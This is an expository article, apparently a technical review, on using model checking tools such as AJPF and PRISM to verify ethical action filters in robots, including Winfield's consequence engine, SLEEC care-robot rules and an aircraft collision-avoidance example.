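# Probabilistic model checking of robots' ethical decisions: estimating likely harm in concrete scenarios

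## Rule-based action filters and the question of likely harm

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of everything a system might do to compute how likely the system is to reach a particular state, such as a breakdown or an accident. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method from work on randomised algorithms in the 1980s to airbags, pacemakers and robots that operate near people. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies it to a robot that uses ethical rules to choose between actions, and computes how often a nearby person would still come to harm.

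The scenario comes from *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014). A robot is heading for a goal. A hole near its route is deep enough to seriously endanger a robot or a person, and a person is walking towards it. The robot has four possible next moves. If it turns left or stands still, it stays safe and the person falls in. If it drives straight on, both fall in. If it turns right, it probably bumps into the person at low speed, which keeps her out of the hole. An ordinary safety rule against hitting people would exclude turning right, the only move that helps her.

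Winfield and his co-authors got the robot to make that move by giving it an action filter, a component that uses ethical rules to remove some of a robot's available actions before the robot picks one. Their filter is a consequence engine, which simulates each available action and ranks the predicted outcomes. Such filters are still laboratory prototypes. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) wrote that no ethical robots existed in the real world and that he expected none for some years.

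### How the consequence engine works

A tracker supplies the engine with the current position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby, and the engine sets up a simulation from those readings. The simulator contains models of the world and its physics, the robot, and anyone nearby, along with an exact copy of the robot's controller. The engine simulates the robot carrying out one candidate action, records what happens to the robot and to the person, and repeats the process for the next candidate.

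It also has to predict what the person will do, and it does so crudely. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes a "ballistic" model, in which the person keeps the same direction and speed unless an obstacle gets in the way. He defends this as a fair picture of somebody walking while staring at a phone. The model predicts one future for each action, without a probability.

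The time available limits how much the engine can consider. On the small wheeled robots of the 2014 experiments, called e-pucks, it ran every half second. The simulator ran at about 600 times real time, so half a second bought about 300 seconds of simulated time. At 10 seconds of look-ahead per action, that is enough for some 30 actions. Ten seconds is not far for an e-puck: about 0.7 metres for the one standing in for the person and at most a metre for the one with the filter. (The hole was virtual too, and the simulator actually ran on a laptop that talked to the robot over WiFi.)

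Next the engine gives each simulated outcome a severity score, which the designer has set at 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall. The robot and the person each get a score for every action. Winfield explains that the collision score in practice stood for simple obstacle avoidance, because the e-puck playing the person swerved before anything touched it.

A separate layer, the safety/ethical logic, then applies an if-then rule to the scores. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule allows the actions that are safe by default. Otherwise, it allows only the actions that leave the person least unsafe. In the hole scenario, the person scores 10 under three of the moves and 4 under the right turn, so the rule allows only the right turn. The second branch does not use the robot's own score, so the robot can endanger itself. Winfield and colleagues point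 out the resemblance to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

Finally, the remaining actions go to the robot's controller, which chooses among them. The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can drive without the engine. The cycle repeats half a second later with updated positions, so the robot can change course during a rescue.

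The program that ran on the e-pucks in 2014 differed slightly from this design. According to Dennis and colleagues, it scored each action with a weighted sum of closeness to the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the people and distance from them, then took the action with the highest total. Suitable weights can reproduce the priorities of the if-then rule, and they report that the 2014 weights did. But a reader cannot tell this from the rule alone and would have to work it out from the weights.

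### Vetoes and rescues

The idea of a separate component that can stop a robot is older than the consequence engine. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that the first implementation is generally credited to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which built an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted any command that involved lethal force, put the evidence about the situation into logical form, and tested the command against a set of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoed any command that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. If a command passed, the governor looked for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. The design assumed that the system could tell legitimate targets from everyone else. This was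 a large assumption, which Arkin's group stated openly, and their case studies gave the system that information.

A system that only vetoes actions cannot send a robot to help someone. Winfield nevertheless described his own engine as a kind of veto, writing in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) that it only rules out actions. Dennis and Fisher treat the same engine as the most obvious example of a system that does more than veto, since the experiment was meant to pull the robot away from its task.

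Both descriptions are right, because a filter can select only from the candidate actions it is given. The 2014 robot considered a grid of 30 points around the hole and the goal. Some of those points lay in the person's path, so when the filter removed the others, only a rescue remained. A later version, for the humanoid robot NAO, considered only a limited set of options that the underlying control system proposed. Dennis and Fisher observe that this control system was already making implicit ethical judgements when it selected which options to propose.

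### Two questions about a filter

Showing that the filter picks the action its rules rank best does not show that people rarely come to harm when it does.

Suppose that the hole lies between the robot and the person, and that the robot can only drive in straight lines. It cannot reach her without falling in first. She scores 10 whatever the robot does, so she is "equally safe" under every action, although none of them helps her. The filter therefore takes the rule's first branch and allows the actions that keep the robot safe. The person falls even though the filter has followed its rule correctly. Conversely, a filter whose rule is coded backwards does no damage if the person always turns round in time.

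The first question has a yes-or-no answer, and a good check covers every prediction that the simulator could pass to the filter. The answer to the second is a number that depends on things outside the filter, such as where everyone starts and how fast they move. In the 2014 trials, for example, the robot diverted a single stand-in for a person every time, but with two of them heading for the hole, it saved at least one in only about 58% of runs, although the code was identical according to Winfield.

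### Model checking and what the agent believes

Model checking addresses the first question by automatically checking every behaviour of a model against a property stated in logic. In the hole scenario, a model checker could go through every sequence of moves open to the robot and the person and confirm that the robot never drives into the hole. Each test run follows only one sequence, so even a thousand runs may miss one in which the robot does drive into the hole.

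Usually somebody has to write the model first, and the model may differ from the software. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) avoids that step by running the agent, the program that makes the robot's decisions, through all its possible executions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) stresses that this model checker examines the code the agent will run in operation, and does so offline, so the check does not slow the robot down. However, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) warn in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that exhaustively checking real programs typically takes much longer than checking a model.

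The properties that AJPF checks often contain the phrase "the agent believes p", where "believes" is a technical term. Agent programs of this type store information about themselves and their surroundings in a data structure called beliefs, which AJPF can read. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) defines the formula B(agent, p) as true if the agent believes p to be true. When the tracker reports that the person is one step from the hole, the robot can add "the person is in danger" to its beliefs.

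Dennis and colleagues deliberately prove properties of the agent's beliefs, even though beliefs can be incomplete or wrong. Ideally, one would prove the safety property □¬bad, which says that nothing bad ever happens (□ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not"). Proving this about a robot requires a model of the world, and the assumptions in that model may end up hidden. So they check □B¬bad instead, which they read as the agent never believing that something bad happens. AJPF can then feed the agent every combination of incoming information and check what it decides, without a theory of how the world produces that information. They state explicitly that the guarantee covers the system's decisions but not the effects of those decisions in the world. For example, if the tracker misplaces the person by half a metre, the robot may believe that she is safe, choose correctly given that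 belief, and let her fall.

### Adding chance and choice

To estimate the harm a decision is likely to cause, the model must include probabilities. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, in which each possible step from one state to the next has a fixed probability. A state describes the whole scene at one moment: where the robot is, where the person is, and whether anyone is in the hole. For example, the robot drives along a set route while the person, at each step, moves one square towards the hole with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where she is.

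A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with added choices. In the hole scenario, the person still moves at random, but at each step the robot can either block her or continue to its goal, and the model assigns no probabilities to these choices. A policy is a rule that picks the robot's action in each state. Under one policy, for example, the robot blocks the person when she is next to the hole and otherwise heads for its goal. An MDP combined with a policy behaves as a Markov chain, so each outcome has a single probability. Without a policy, a model checker can still find the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce.

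An action filter is only part of a policy, because it removes some actions and leaves the controller to choose among the rest. If the modeller also states how the controller chooses (by taking the action nearest the goal, for instance), the robot's behaviour is fully specified and a Markov chain is enough to model it. Otherwise the model is an MDP, and two robots with the same filter could let different numbers of people fall.

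The probability of harm is the probability that a run of the model reaches a state labelled as harmful, so it depends on the choice of labels. In the hole scenario, a robot that blocks people more readily may prevent falls but cause more collisions, so the probability of harm can go down or up depending on whether a collision counts as harm.

PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and its competitor Storm can each handle both kinds of model, so none of this needs special software for ethics. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial, mostly about MDPs, that goes from writing the model in Python to extracting a policy from it.

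### What makes a scenario concrete

*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a 2021 set of slides by Dennis, lists kinds of properties one might want to prove about an ethical reasoning system. One is that the program always picks the least bad option according to its own theory. Others are sanity checks, such as whether it respects a legal constraint. Dennis also lists "scenario probing", which means exploring specific cases to see whether the system makes the "correct" choice. She is right to put "correct" in quotation marks, because the standard for correctness has to come from outside the program.

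Dennis adds that scenario probing can allow some forms of risk evaluation. In her example of the robot and the hole, AJPF can export the result of its exploration to PRISM, which can then calculate the probability that a person falls in.

That calculation requires a concrete scenario that specifies the layout, the starting positions, the possible moves, the people's behaviour and when the run ends. PRISM cannot compute a probability from a description such as "a robot near a hole with people about". The ending is the easiest item to forget, but it affects the result. If nobody blocks the person who moves towards the hole with probability 0.5 at each step, she may well not have fallen in after a few steps, but she falls in with probability 1 if the run never ends.

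## Checking that the filter follows its rules

Checking a filter against its rules first requires writing the rules down exactly. The if-then rule of 2014 has a gap, because its first branch allows only the robot's safe actions and there may be none. AJPF runs Java programs, but the e-puck code was in Python, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote the consequence engine in a small language of their own that AJPF could run. The prototype took them less than a week.

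### The filter in symbols

For each action, the simulator in the rewritten engine returns a list of pairs such as (human, hole), which means that a human falls into the hole. A severity map gives each outcome a score. The designer also supplies a precedence order, which ranks the kinds of actor in the scene (humans and robots in the hole scenario) by whose welfare comes first.

Write S(h, a) for the total severity of everything the simulator predicts for actors of kind h if the robot takes action a. The basic step of the filter keeps the actions with the lowest total:

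keep(h, A) = { a in A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′) for every a′ in A }

The filter first applies this step for the highest-ranked kind of actor, using the full list of actions. It then repeats the step for each lower-ranked kind in turn, using only the actions that have survived so far. When humans rank above robots, the output is keep(robot, keep(human, A)). A routine outside the filter then picks the surviving action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

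The scores that Winfield and colleagues gave for the hole scenario make a convenient test.

| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead Left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead Right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand Still | 0 | 10 |

With humans first, the filter keeps only Ahead Right, which has the lowest human score, 4. The robot's scores then make no difference, because only one action is left. With robots first, the filter keeps Ahead Left and Stand Still, which share the lowest robot score, 0. Both score 10 for the human, so the second pass removes neither, and the human falls in, whichever action the robot takes.

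Here the human-first filter gives the same result as the 2014 rule, but in other cases their results can differ. Suppose the robot had a fifth action that also left the human with a 4 but dropped the robot into the hole. The 2014 rule would allow both that action and Ahead Right, since its second branch doesn't use the robot's score. The 2015 filter would keep only Ahead Right, because the robot's score breaks the tie. The 2015 filter also closes the gap in the old rule, because some action always has the lowest total and so at least one always passes to the controller, however bad they all are.

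The precedence order is strict, so the smallest difference for the human outweighs any difference for the robot. Dennis and colleagues list this among the faults of their language, which cannot, for example, let a robot move "too close" to a person to avoid its own destruction. The language also cannot treat the same outcome as worse in one context than in another.

Within one kind of actor, by contrast, the filter adds harms together. The authors wanted this so that the filter could take account of several people at once, but it means that the filter's choice can depend on the exact scores. With the 2014 scores, an action that bumps into three people totals 12 and an action that lets one person fall totals 10, so the filter would keep the action that lets the person fall.

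The sum does not weight outcomes by their probability. A predicted outcome is either on an action's list or not. If blocking the person works nine times in ten and the simulator shows a success, the action gets the same score as one that always works.

### Checking every combination of predictions

Dennis and colleagues then checked the filter independently of any particular environment. Since AJPF's properties refer to beliefs and the engine had none, they extended the engine to store its predictions and selected actions as beliefs. They also replaced the simulator with a stand-in that offers four abstract actions, a1 to a4, and gives each one all, some or none of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision.

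That makes 16 possible predictions for each action and 65,536 (16⁴) combinations for the four actions together. AJPF explored all of them. Many could never come from a real simulator, but including them makes the result hold for any simulator, accurate or not, that reports these four outcomes.

The main property they proved is that whenever the filter selects a1 and the prediction for a1 includes a human in the hole, the predictions for a2, a3 and a4 do too. The filter therefore lets somebody fall only if every alternative also appears to end in a fall.

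A badly configured filter would fail this test. The robot-first order fails on the 2014 scores because it keeps Ahead Left, even though Ahead Right would keep the human out of the hole. A severity map that gave falls and collisions the same score would also fail, because an action that led only to a fall would tie with one that led only to a collision, and the filter would keep both.

They proved a similar property for the robot. The selected action drops the robot into the hole only if every other action would do the same, put a human in the hole, or involve a human in a collision. Together, the proofs show that the filter applies the priorities its designers intended. The designers had to supply those priorities themselves, because the language provides no way to work out what is right.

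### The NAO robots

The 2015 proofs apply to a Java rewrite of the Python program that drove the e-pucks. The Python program itself was not checked, and a translation error could have made the two behave differently. To narrow that gap, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a Python library for writing decision rules in terms of beliefs, and a translator that automatically turns those rules into a model for AJPF. The same rules then controlled a NAO robot in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, where a second NAO played the human and one of two objects counted as dangerous.

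The rules follow Asimov's three laws, which were chosen because they are familiar and simple, and are not presented as a workable code of ethics. The robot chooses between tasks, each of which is a place to walk to. It prefers the task that keeps the human further from danger. If the tasks are equal on that, it prefers the one that brings it closer to an objective the human has ordered, and then the one that keeps the robot itself further from danger. If the tasks are still tied, it chooses the shorter walk when the human is close to danger, and otherwise the task that gives it longer to wait at the meeting point.

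The version checked in AJPF uses the results of comparisons between tasks instead of severity totals. Bremner and colleagues explain that a single overall score is hard for people to follow, and hard to check because arbitrary numbers can make the set of states enormous or infinite. On danger to the human, for example, task 1 may be better than task 2, worse, or not meaningfully different, and the model checker tries all three possibilities.

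They proved one property for each law. As the paper explains them in words, they are:

- The robot never selects a task that puts the human in significant danger unless the alternative puts the human in greater danger.
- If it selects a task that leaves it further from the ordered objective, the alternative would have put the human in more danger.
- If it selects a task that puts it in more danger, the alternative would have put the human in more danger or left the robot much further from its objective.

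(The printed formulas use the comparison sign in both directions, so the wording is a better guide than the symbols.)

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and each property took between 43 and 52 seconds to check on a desktop computer. With three tasks, the run was stopped after a week. The number of possible inputs helps explain the increase. Two tasks make one pair to compare, with three possible results for each of the three laws and two for each tie-break. The human may also be close to danger or not, which gives up to 216 combinations. Three tasks make three pairs and over 2.5 million combinations.

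Many of those combinations are impossible. For example, one has task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task is then best, so the program selects none. AJPF found such a case when checking whether the robot always ends up with a task. The check was then restricted to consistent comparisons. With that restriction, the three-task model had 1,708,076 states, and checking each of the three properties took 64 to 76 hours.

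The proofs now depend on the assumption, which Bremner and colleagues defend informally in a supplement. They argue that distances and times cannot be ordered in a cycle, so comparisons based on them cannot form one. But they also have to assume that no two tasks share exactly the same distance or time. If two tasks tied on everything, the robot might select nothing, a problem they leave to future work. They also point to a method for monitoring a robot in use, which can react when an assumption behind the proof does not hold.

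The paper argues that checking three tasks is enough, because the robot generates three extra tasks when the existing ones would let the human come too close to danger. In the rescue trials, however, the program compared five: the two objects and three points where the robot could intercept the human. The properties compare tasks in pairs, so they probably hold for five as well, but AJPF did not check that.

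The proof also doesn't check whether the safety thresholds are sensible. In most of the trials, a task counted as safe enough for the human if it kept them at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. Below that distance, the program compared tasks by how close they brought the human to danger. AJPF received only the results of these comparisons, not the threshold itself. The same proof would hold with a threshold of one centimetre, even though the robot would then treat almost any approach to danger as acceptable.

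Bremner and colleagues believe theirs was the first formally verified ethical robot, and add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario. Their proof covered the decision module, but not the simulator, the planner that proposed the meeting points or the robot's walking.

### Right reasons and bad outcomes

Bremner and colleagues write that one can show that an agent in an unpredictable world acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

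A "reason" here is a belief or calculation in the program that the choice depends on. If the robot steps into somebody's path, the proof rules out that it did so to shorten its own walk while a safer option for that person was available. This matters because a robot that saves people by accident may stop doing so when its route changes. Still, the reasons are right only relative to the laws the designers chose and the information the robot had.

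That information includes predictions, which may be wrong. Suppose the simulator always predicts that a person will stop when the robot blocks her way, but in reality one person in five walks round the robot and falls. The filter would still have the robot block her every time, which is correct by its rules. If only one person in fifty walked round and fell, the filter would make the same choices and the same proof would hold.

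In the NAO trials, the simulator's estimates of the robots' walking times were inaccurate, so in one rescue the robot reached the human from the side instead of meeting it head-on. The rescue still worked because the robot replanned about once a second and moved at roughly twice the human's speed. The same error might have made the rescue fail if the human had walked faster.

Sometimes the robot also has no good action, as when the hole lies between it and the person. The main property of the 2015 proof permits a fall in such cases. The robot can also cause these cases, because the engine simulates one action at a time. An action that looks harmless can leave the robot where it can no longer help.

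In 4,096 of the 65,536 combinations in the exhaustive check, or one in sixteen, all four actions put a human in the hole. This fraction describes the stand-in simulator, not how often a robot would face such a situation, because AJPF tries every possible combination and counts everyday and absurd situations equally. A robot that works in an empty car park and one that works beside an open trench could share the same filter and the same proof, and the fraction would be one in sixteen for both.

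### Checking social and ethical rules

More recent work checks more complex rules than "humans before robots". Much of it concerns SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users write together for a particular machine. A typical rule has a trigger and a response, followed by exceptions that begin with "unless".

Before a computer can check a rule that contains "unless", the word needs a precise definition. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) work through a rule for a care-home robot. The robot should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them. They argue that "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A", and that whatever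 follows "in which case" settles what happens when B is true. If "A unless B" instead meant "A if and only if not B", then "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" would forbid opening them for anyone undressed, and the exception for distress would contradict it.

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) follow a set of such rules from first draft to verified design. Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time.

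Automatic checks found two faults in these rules before anyone considered a robot design. If a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, one rule requires a call that another forbids. The proposed repair shortens the ban on calling to one minute. The second fault is worse. An unconscious user cannot agree to a call, so a robot that followed the rules perfectly would leave that person on the floor without calling anyone. The proposed repair applies the ban only to responsive users, so the robot needs a way to check whether a user is responsive, such as asking if they are all right.

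Such checks test the rules themselves, which the proofs about the consequence engine took as given. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for these checks, defines a rule set as insufficient if a machine can obey every rule and still do something undesirable. However, someone must first list the undesirable behaviours, and the tool can check only for those.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, look for different faults. They write ethical rules with graded terms such as "high" risk and convert them into a network that a program can search for missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. Their system calculates a level of ethical risk from rules that human experts wrote, so the level is not a probability of harm. The rules could pass all four checks and still produce a low risk level for a dangerous situation.

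Once the rules are in order, engineers check whether a robot design follows them, a step called conformance checking. They draw the design as a diagram with a precise mathematical meaning, and a model checker compares the design's possible behaviour with the rules. If the design can break a rule, the tool produces a sequence of events in which it does. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) deals with enforcing such rules while the system is running.

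Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a design that puts finishing the current task ahead of responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and another two to call for help. The rule allows four minutes in total, so the design fails the check and the engineers have to change it.

Passing the check would mean that no sequence of events in the model breaks a rule. This result would apply to the physical robot only as far as the robot matches the model. The check would also start from the event "human on floor", which the robot's sensors have to produce. If the camera misses a fall, that event never occurs, and the robot could leave the person lying there all night without breaking the rule.

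A failed check shows that a problem can occur, but not how often. The sequence with the late call is reason enough to fix the delay. How often a user would wait five minutes depends on how often that person falls and how much of the day the robot spends fetching things, and the rules contain neither figure.

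## Turning a scenario into a probabilistic model

To estimate how often the late call would happen, somebody has to put numbers on how often the user falls and how long the robot spends on errands. PRISM reads such numbers from a written model. This complete example describes a person two squares from falling into a hole, with no robot to stop her:

```
dtmc
module person
  d : [0..2] init 2;
  [] d>0 -> 0.5:(d'=d-1) + 0.5:(d'=d);
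  [] d=0 -> 1:(d'=0);
endmodule
```

In the first line, `dtmc` means that the model is a discrete-time Markov chain. The variable `d` is her distance from the hole, and `d'` is its value after the next step. As in the earlier examples, she has an even chance at each step of moving one square closer. When `d` reaches 0, she is in the hole and stays there. Even a model this small involves several decisions, and each can change the probability of harm.

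### States and steps

A state gives a value to every variable in the model. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, so any part of the past that still matters needs a variable. Suppose a person on a grid is walking straight towards a hole three squares away and is certain to reach it in three steps. If the state records her square but not her heading, and the modeller makes each of four directions equally likely at every step, the same walk has a probability of only 1/64.

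Extra variables make the model larger. On a 5 by 5 grid, the positions of one robot and one person give 625 combinations, and adding four headings for the person raises that to 2,500.

The model also needs separate variables for the true state and the robot's estimate of it. If one variable stands for both, the tracker can never be wrong in the model, and the result leaves out every accident that starts with a tracking error.

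Each transition takes one unit of time, whose length the modeller chooses. If the unit is too long, events can happen between steps without appearing in any state. For example, a robot and a person who meet head-on in a corridor may swap squares in one step, so they never share a square and the model records no collision.

The probabilities have to match the length of the time step. Suppose a person who is standing still has a 50% chance of setting off within any given second. With half-second steps, the right probability per step is about 0.29. A modeller who halves the step but keeps 0.5 gives the person a 75% chance of setting off within a second.

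When software generates the model, its steps may not correspond to any fixed length of time. Ye and Woodcock (2024), in *RoboCertProb*, describe a robot that flips a coin before each move and then goes left or right along a line. In the generated Markov chain, a single move takes five steps, because reaching the coin flip, changing the position and signalling the move all count separately. A question about the next ten steps would cover only two moves, so they advise against step limits in specifications.

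### Turns, harm and endings

Suppose one empty square lies between the person and the hole, and the robot is beside that square. If the robot moves first, it steps in and blocks her. If she moves first, she takes the square with probability 0.5, in which case the robot can no longer get between her and the hole. If they move at the same time, they collide in that square with probability 0.5. The robot has the same program in all three cases. In PRISM, two parts of a model move together if their commands share an action name, so leaving out a name can change who is harmed in the model.

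The modeller then labels the states that count as harm. The label should depend on what happens in the modelled world. If it depends on the robot's belief that somebody has fallen, falls that the tracker misses won't count as harm. Labelling any approach within half a metre as harmful overcounts harm, because it includes near misses as well as injuries.

Every state in a Markov chain needs a next step, even after the scenario has ended. Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic modelling and verification using RoboChart and PRISM*, model a mail-delivery robot that can run out of power away from its charger. Their software adds a loop from the stranded state back to itself, so the model keeps taking steps in which nothing happens. The last command in the model of the person creates the same kind of loop once she has fallen.

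Ending the run when the robot reaches its goal can make a hasty robot look safe. Using the same time limit for every robot avoids this. For example, if a robot ignores the person two squares from falling and reaches its goal in two steps, the probability that she has fallen by then is 0.25. If another robot ignores her and takes four steps, the probability is 0.69. Neither robot helped her, and the slower one looks worse only because its run lasted longer.

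### Probabilities and open choices

PRISM assumes a closed world, in which nothing outside the model can affect what happens, so the modeller has to include whatever people, sensors and the surroundings might do. The frequency of some of these events is known, such as how often a radar misses an object in tests, but for others it is not. In the mail-delivery model, for example, Ye and colleagues do not specify how likely each office is to request a delivery.

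If the modeller doesn't know which way a person will turn, leaving the choice open in the model shows the uncertainty as a range of results. Entering 0.5 instead gives a single figure that looks as precise as one based on measurements.

Leaving everything open can produce a range that is too wide to be useful. If every step the person takes is an open choice, the probability of harm may range from 0, for somebody who never goes near the hole, to 1, for somebody who dodges the robot and heads for it. If the robot's actions are open too, the highest probability comes from the worst behaviour of both, so the modeller cannot use it to judge how well the robot could protect an ordinary pedestrian.

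### Exporting an agent program to PRISM

The robot's part of the model can come directly from its program. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster extended AJPF to output a model that PRISM can read.

As AJPF explores the program's possible executions, it numbers the states and records which state can follow which. It also records which facts mentioned in the property are true in each state. AJPF normally uses the resulting graph for its own yes-or-no checks. The graph recorded the branches but not their probabilities, so the authors added a Java class called Choice.

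A Choice object holds a list of options, each with a probability. The export then works as follows:

1. In normal execution, the object draws a random number and uses it to pick an option, so an option with probability 0.9 comes up about nine times in ten.
2. Under AJPF, substitute code intercepts the draw and creates one branch for every option. Branching on the random number itself would create 2⁶⁴ branches.
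3. A listener, which is code that monitors AJPF's progress, reads the probability of the current option and attaches it to the branch.
4. The exporter writes the labelled graph as a Markov chain, with one command for each state that lists the possible next states and their probabilities.

The exported file is a Markov chain, so it has no place for a choice that the modeller would rather leave open.

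### An aircraft with an unreliable radar

One example is an unmanned aircraft that has to avoid collisions using a radar that is 90% reliable. The agent program has three plans: take off, fly normally once airborne, and evade if it believes there will be a collision. The agent's programming language has no probabilities. They are in a separate Java program that represents the environment. In that program, a Choice object determines whether the radar's warning reaches the agent.

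The model tracks two facts. One is whether a collision is coming, regardless of whether the agent has noticed. The other is whether the agent's last action was an evasive manoeuvre. Part of the exported file looks like this, with shorter variable names and a small rounding error removed:

```
dtmc
module jpfModel
  state : [0..15] init 0;
  evade : bool init false;
  collision : bool init false;
  ...
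  [] state=3 -> 0.9:(state'=4)  & (evade'=false) & (collision'=true)
              + 0.1:(state'=11) & (evade'=false) & (collision'=true);
  ...
endmodule
```

From state 3, the next step always brings a threat of collision. On the branch to state 4 the agent receives the warning and goes on to evade. On the branch to state 11 it doesn't receive the warning. The property they checked is:

```
P=? [ G (collision => F evade) ]
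```

`G` means "at every moment", `F` means "eventually", and `P=?` marks a probability to be calculated. PRISM calculated a 90% probability that every threat of collision in a run is eventually followed by an evasive manoeuvre.

For comparison, they used AJPF alone to check that whenever the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually evades. If a warning is missed, the agent never forms that belief, so the property still holds. The program can therefore pass this check even though the aircraft fails to evade in one run out of ten.

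A 90% reliable radar should produce an answer of 90%, and Dennis and colleagues check the exporter by comparing the method's results with expected figures like this one. They repeated the exercise with a larger program, with 22 plans divided between two agents, in which the aircraft first has to get clearance from air traffic control to taxi, line up and take off. Its collision sensor is also 90% accurate, and PRISM again gave a probability of 0.9 for evading and 0.1 for failing to. The result also shows that the program introduces no failures of its own. If it mishandled some of the warnings it received, the probability of evading would be below 0.9.

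However, the 0.1 is not the probability of a mid-air collision. Every run of the model includes another aircraft on a collision course, but not every flight does. The model also gives the sensor, in effect, only one chance to detect the threat. With three independent chances at 90% each, the probability of at least one warning would be 99.9%. Finally, the property counts any evasive manoeuvre as a success, even one that would not have avoided the other aircraft.

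### What the export gains and loses

The export keeps AJPF's advantage of working from the program itself. If a programmer deleted the small aircraft's plan for responding to a collision warning, the next export would include the mistake, and the probability of evading would fall from 0.9 to 0. A separate handwritten model would still give 0.9 until somebody updated it.

Someone still had to write the environment by hand, deciding that a threat would arise, that the radar would miss it one time in ten, and that a missed warning would not be repeated. For a robot near a hole, the handwritten environment would include everything the people do.

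The export also adds a second tool that has to work correctly. Dennis and colleagues raise this point about SPIN, a non-probabilistic model checker to which they also export programs. If a regulator requires approved tools, both AJPF and SPIN would need approval, and perhaps the combination as well. The same applies to PRISM. Their printed example shows why the export needs checking. AJPF's listing has the aircraft evading in state 6, but the exported command that leads to state 6 still marks it as not evading. The next command corrects this. The mismatch may be only a slip in the figure. It doesn't affect questions about what eventually happens, but it could change the answer to a question about a particular step.

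Generating the model can also be slow. The aircraft models were small, and those with 16 to 408 states took 1 to 19 seconds to generate. PRISM then took 1.3 seconds for each. For a program that coordinates four satellites, generating the model took 11 to 22 minutes, while SPIN's part took less than half a minute.

Dennis, Fisher and Webster claimed in an earlier workshop version, *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, that exporting made checking more efficient. The later paper calls this unclear for a single run. Checking the simplest satellite property took 11 minutes 20 seconds in AJPF alone and one second longer with the export. Exporting saves time when a model is generated once and used to check several properties. Those properties can only involve the facts that AJPF recorded, so checking for a new kind of harm may require a new export.

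### Writing the model by hand or from a diagram

A handwritten PRISM model can be very short. Ye and colleagues give one for a robot that wanders along a corridor, with three commands for its movement. The robot goes right at the left end, left at the right end, and anywhere else it goes left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. A reader can check every number, and the modeller can make each step represent one move. But the commands describe what the modeller thinks the robot's program does, so if the program has a bug at the end of the corridor, the model won't contain it.

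The third route starts from RoboChart, a notation in which engineers draw a robot's controller as states connected by arrows. Where the robot chooses at random, the diagram has a probabilistic junction, whose outgoing arrows carry probabilities that must add up to 1. For instance, the mail-delivery robot moves at random between neighbouring offices, so from office 1 it stays put, goes to office 2 or goes to office 4, each with probability 1/3. A program called RoboTool turns the diagram into a PRISM model, and PRISM can then calculate the probability that the battery runs out at a particular office.

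In Ye and colleagues' examples, translation took a couple of seconds and checking took minutes. RoboTool translates the design without running the robot's program, so the result applies to the program only if the program follows the design. It can also generate code from RoboChart models, which should make a mismatch less likely.

The 2021 translation could not handle some features of RoboChart, most importantly timing, such as a wait of a fixed length or a deadline for reading a sensor. No one had yet proved that the PRISM models agree with the mathematical definition of RoboChart that other checks use. Ye and Woodcock later defined the meaning of RoboChart directly in terms of Markov chains and MDPs. They derived this definition from the PRISM translation, so its agreement with the translation is not independent evidence that the translation is right.

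They also added a way to specify inputs from the environment, though the engineer still has to supply those inputs, as with the other two routes. They used the method on the controllers of a painting robot and a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light.

### Ties between actions

A filter can leave several equally ranked actions, as the robot-first filter did with Ahead Left and Stand Still. The routine that picks the action nearest the goal may then find two equally near. Suppose one leads to harm with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6.

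If the program always takes the first action on its list, the probability of harm is 0.2 or 0.6, depending on the order of the list. If the program flips a fair coin, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. A Markov chain can represent either program. If the modeller leaves the choice open, the actions have no assigned probabilities, so the model must be an MDP and the result is a range from 0.2 to 0.6.

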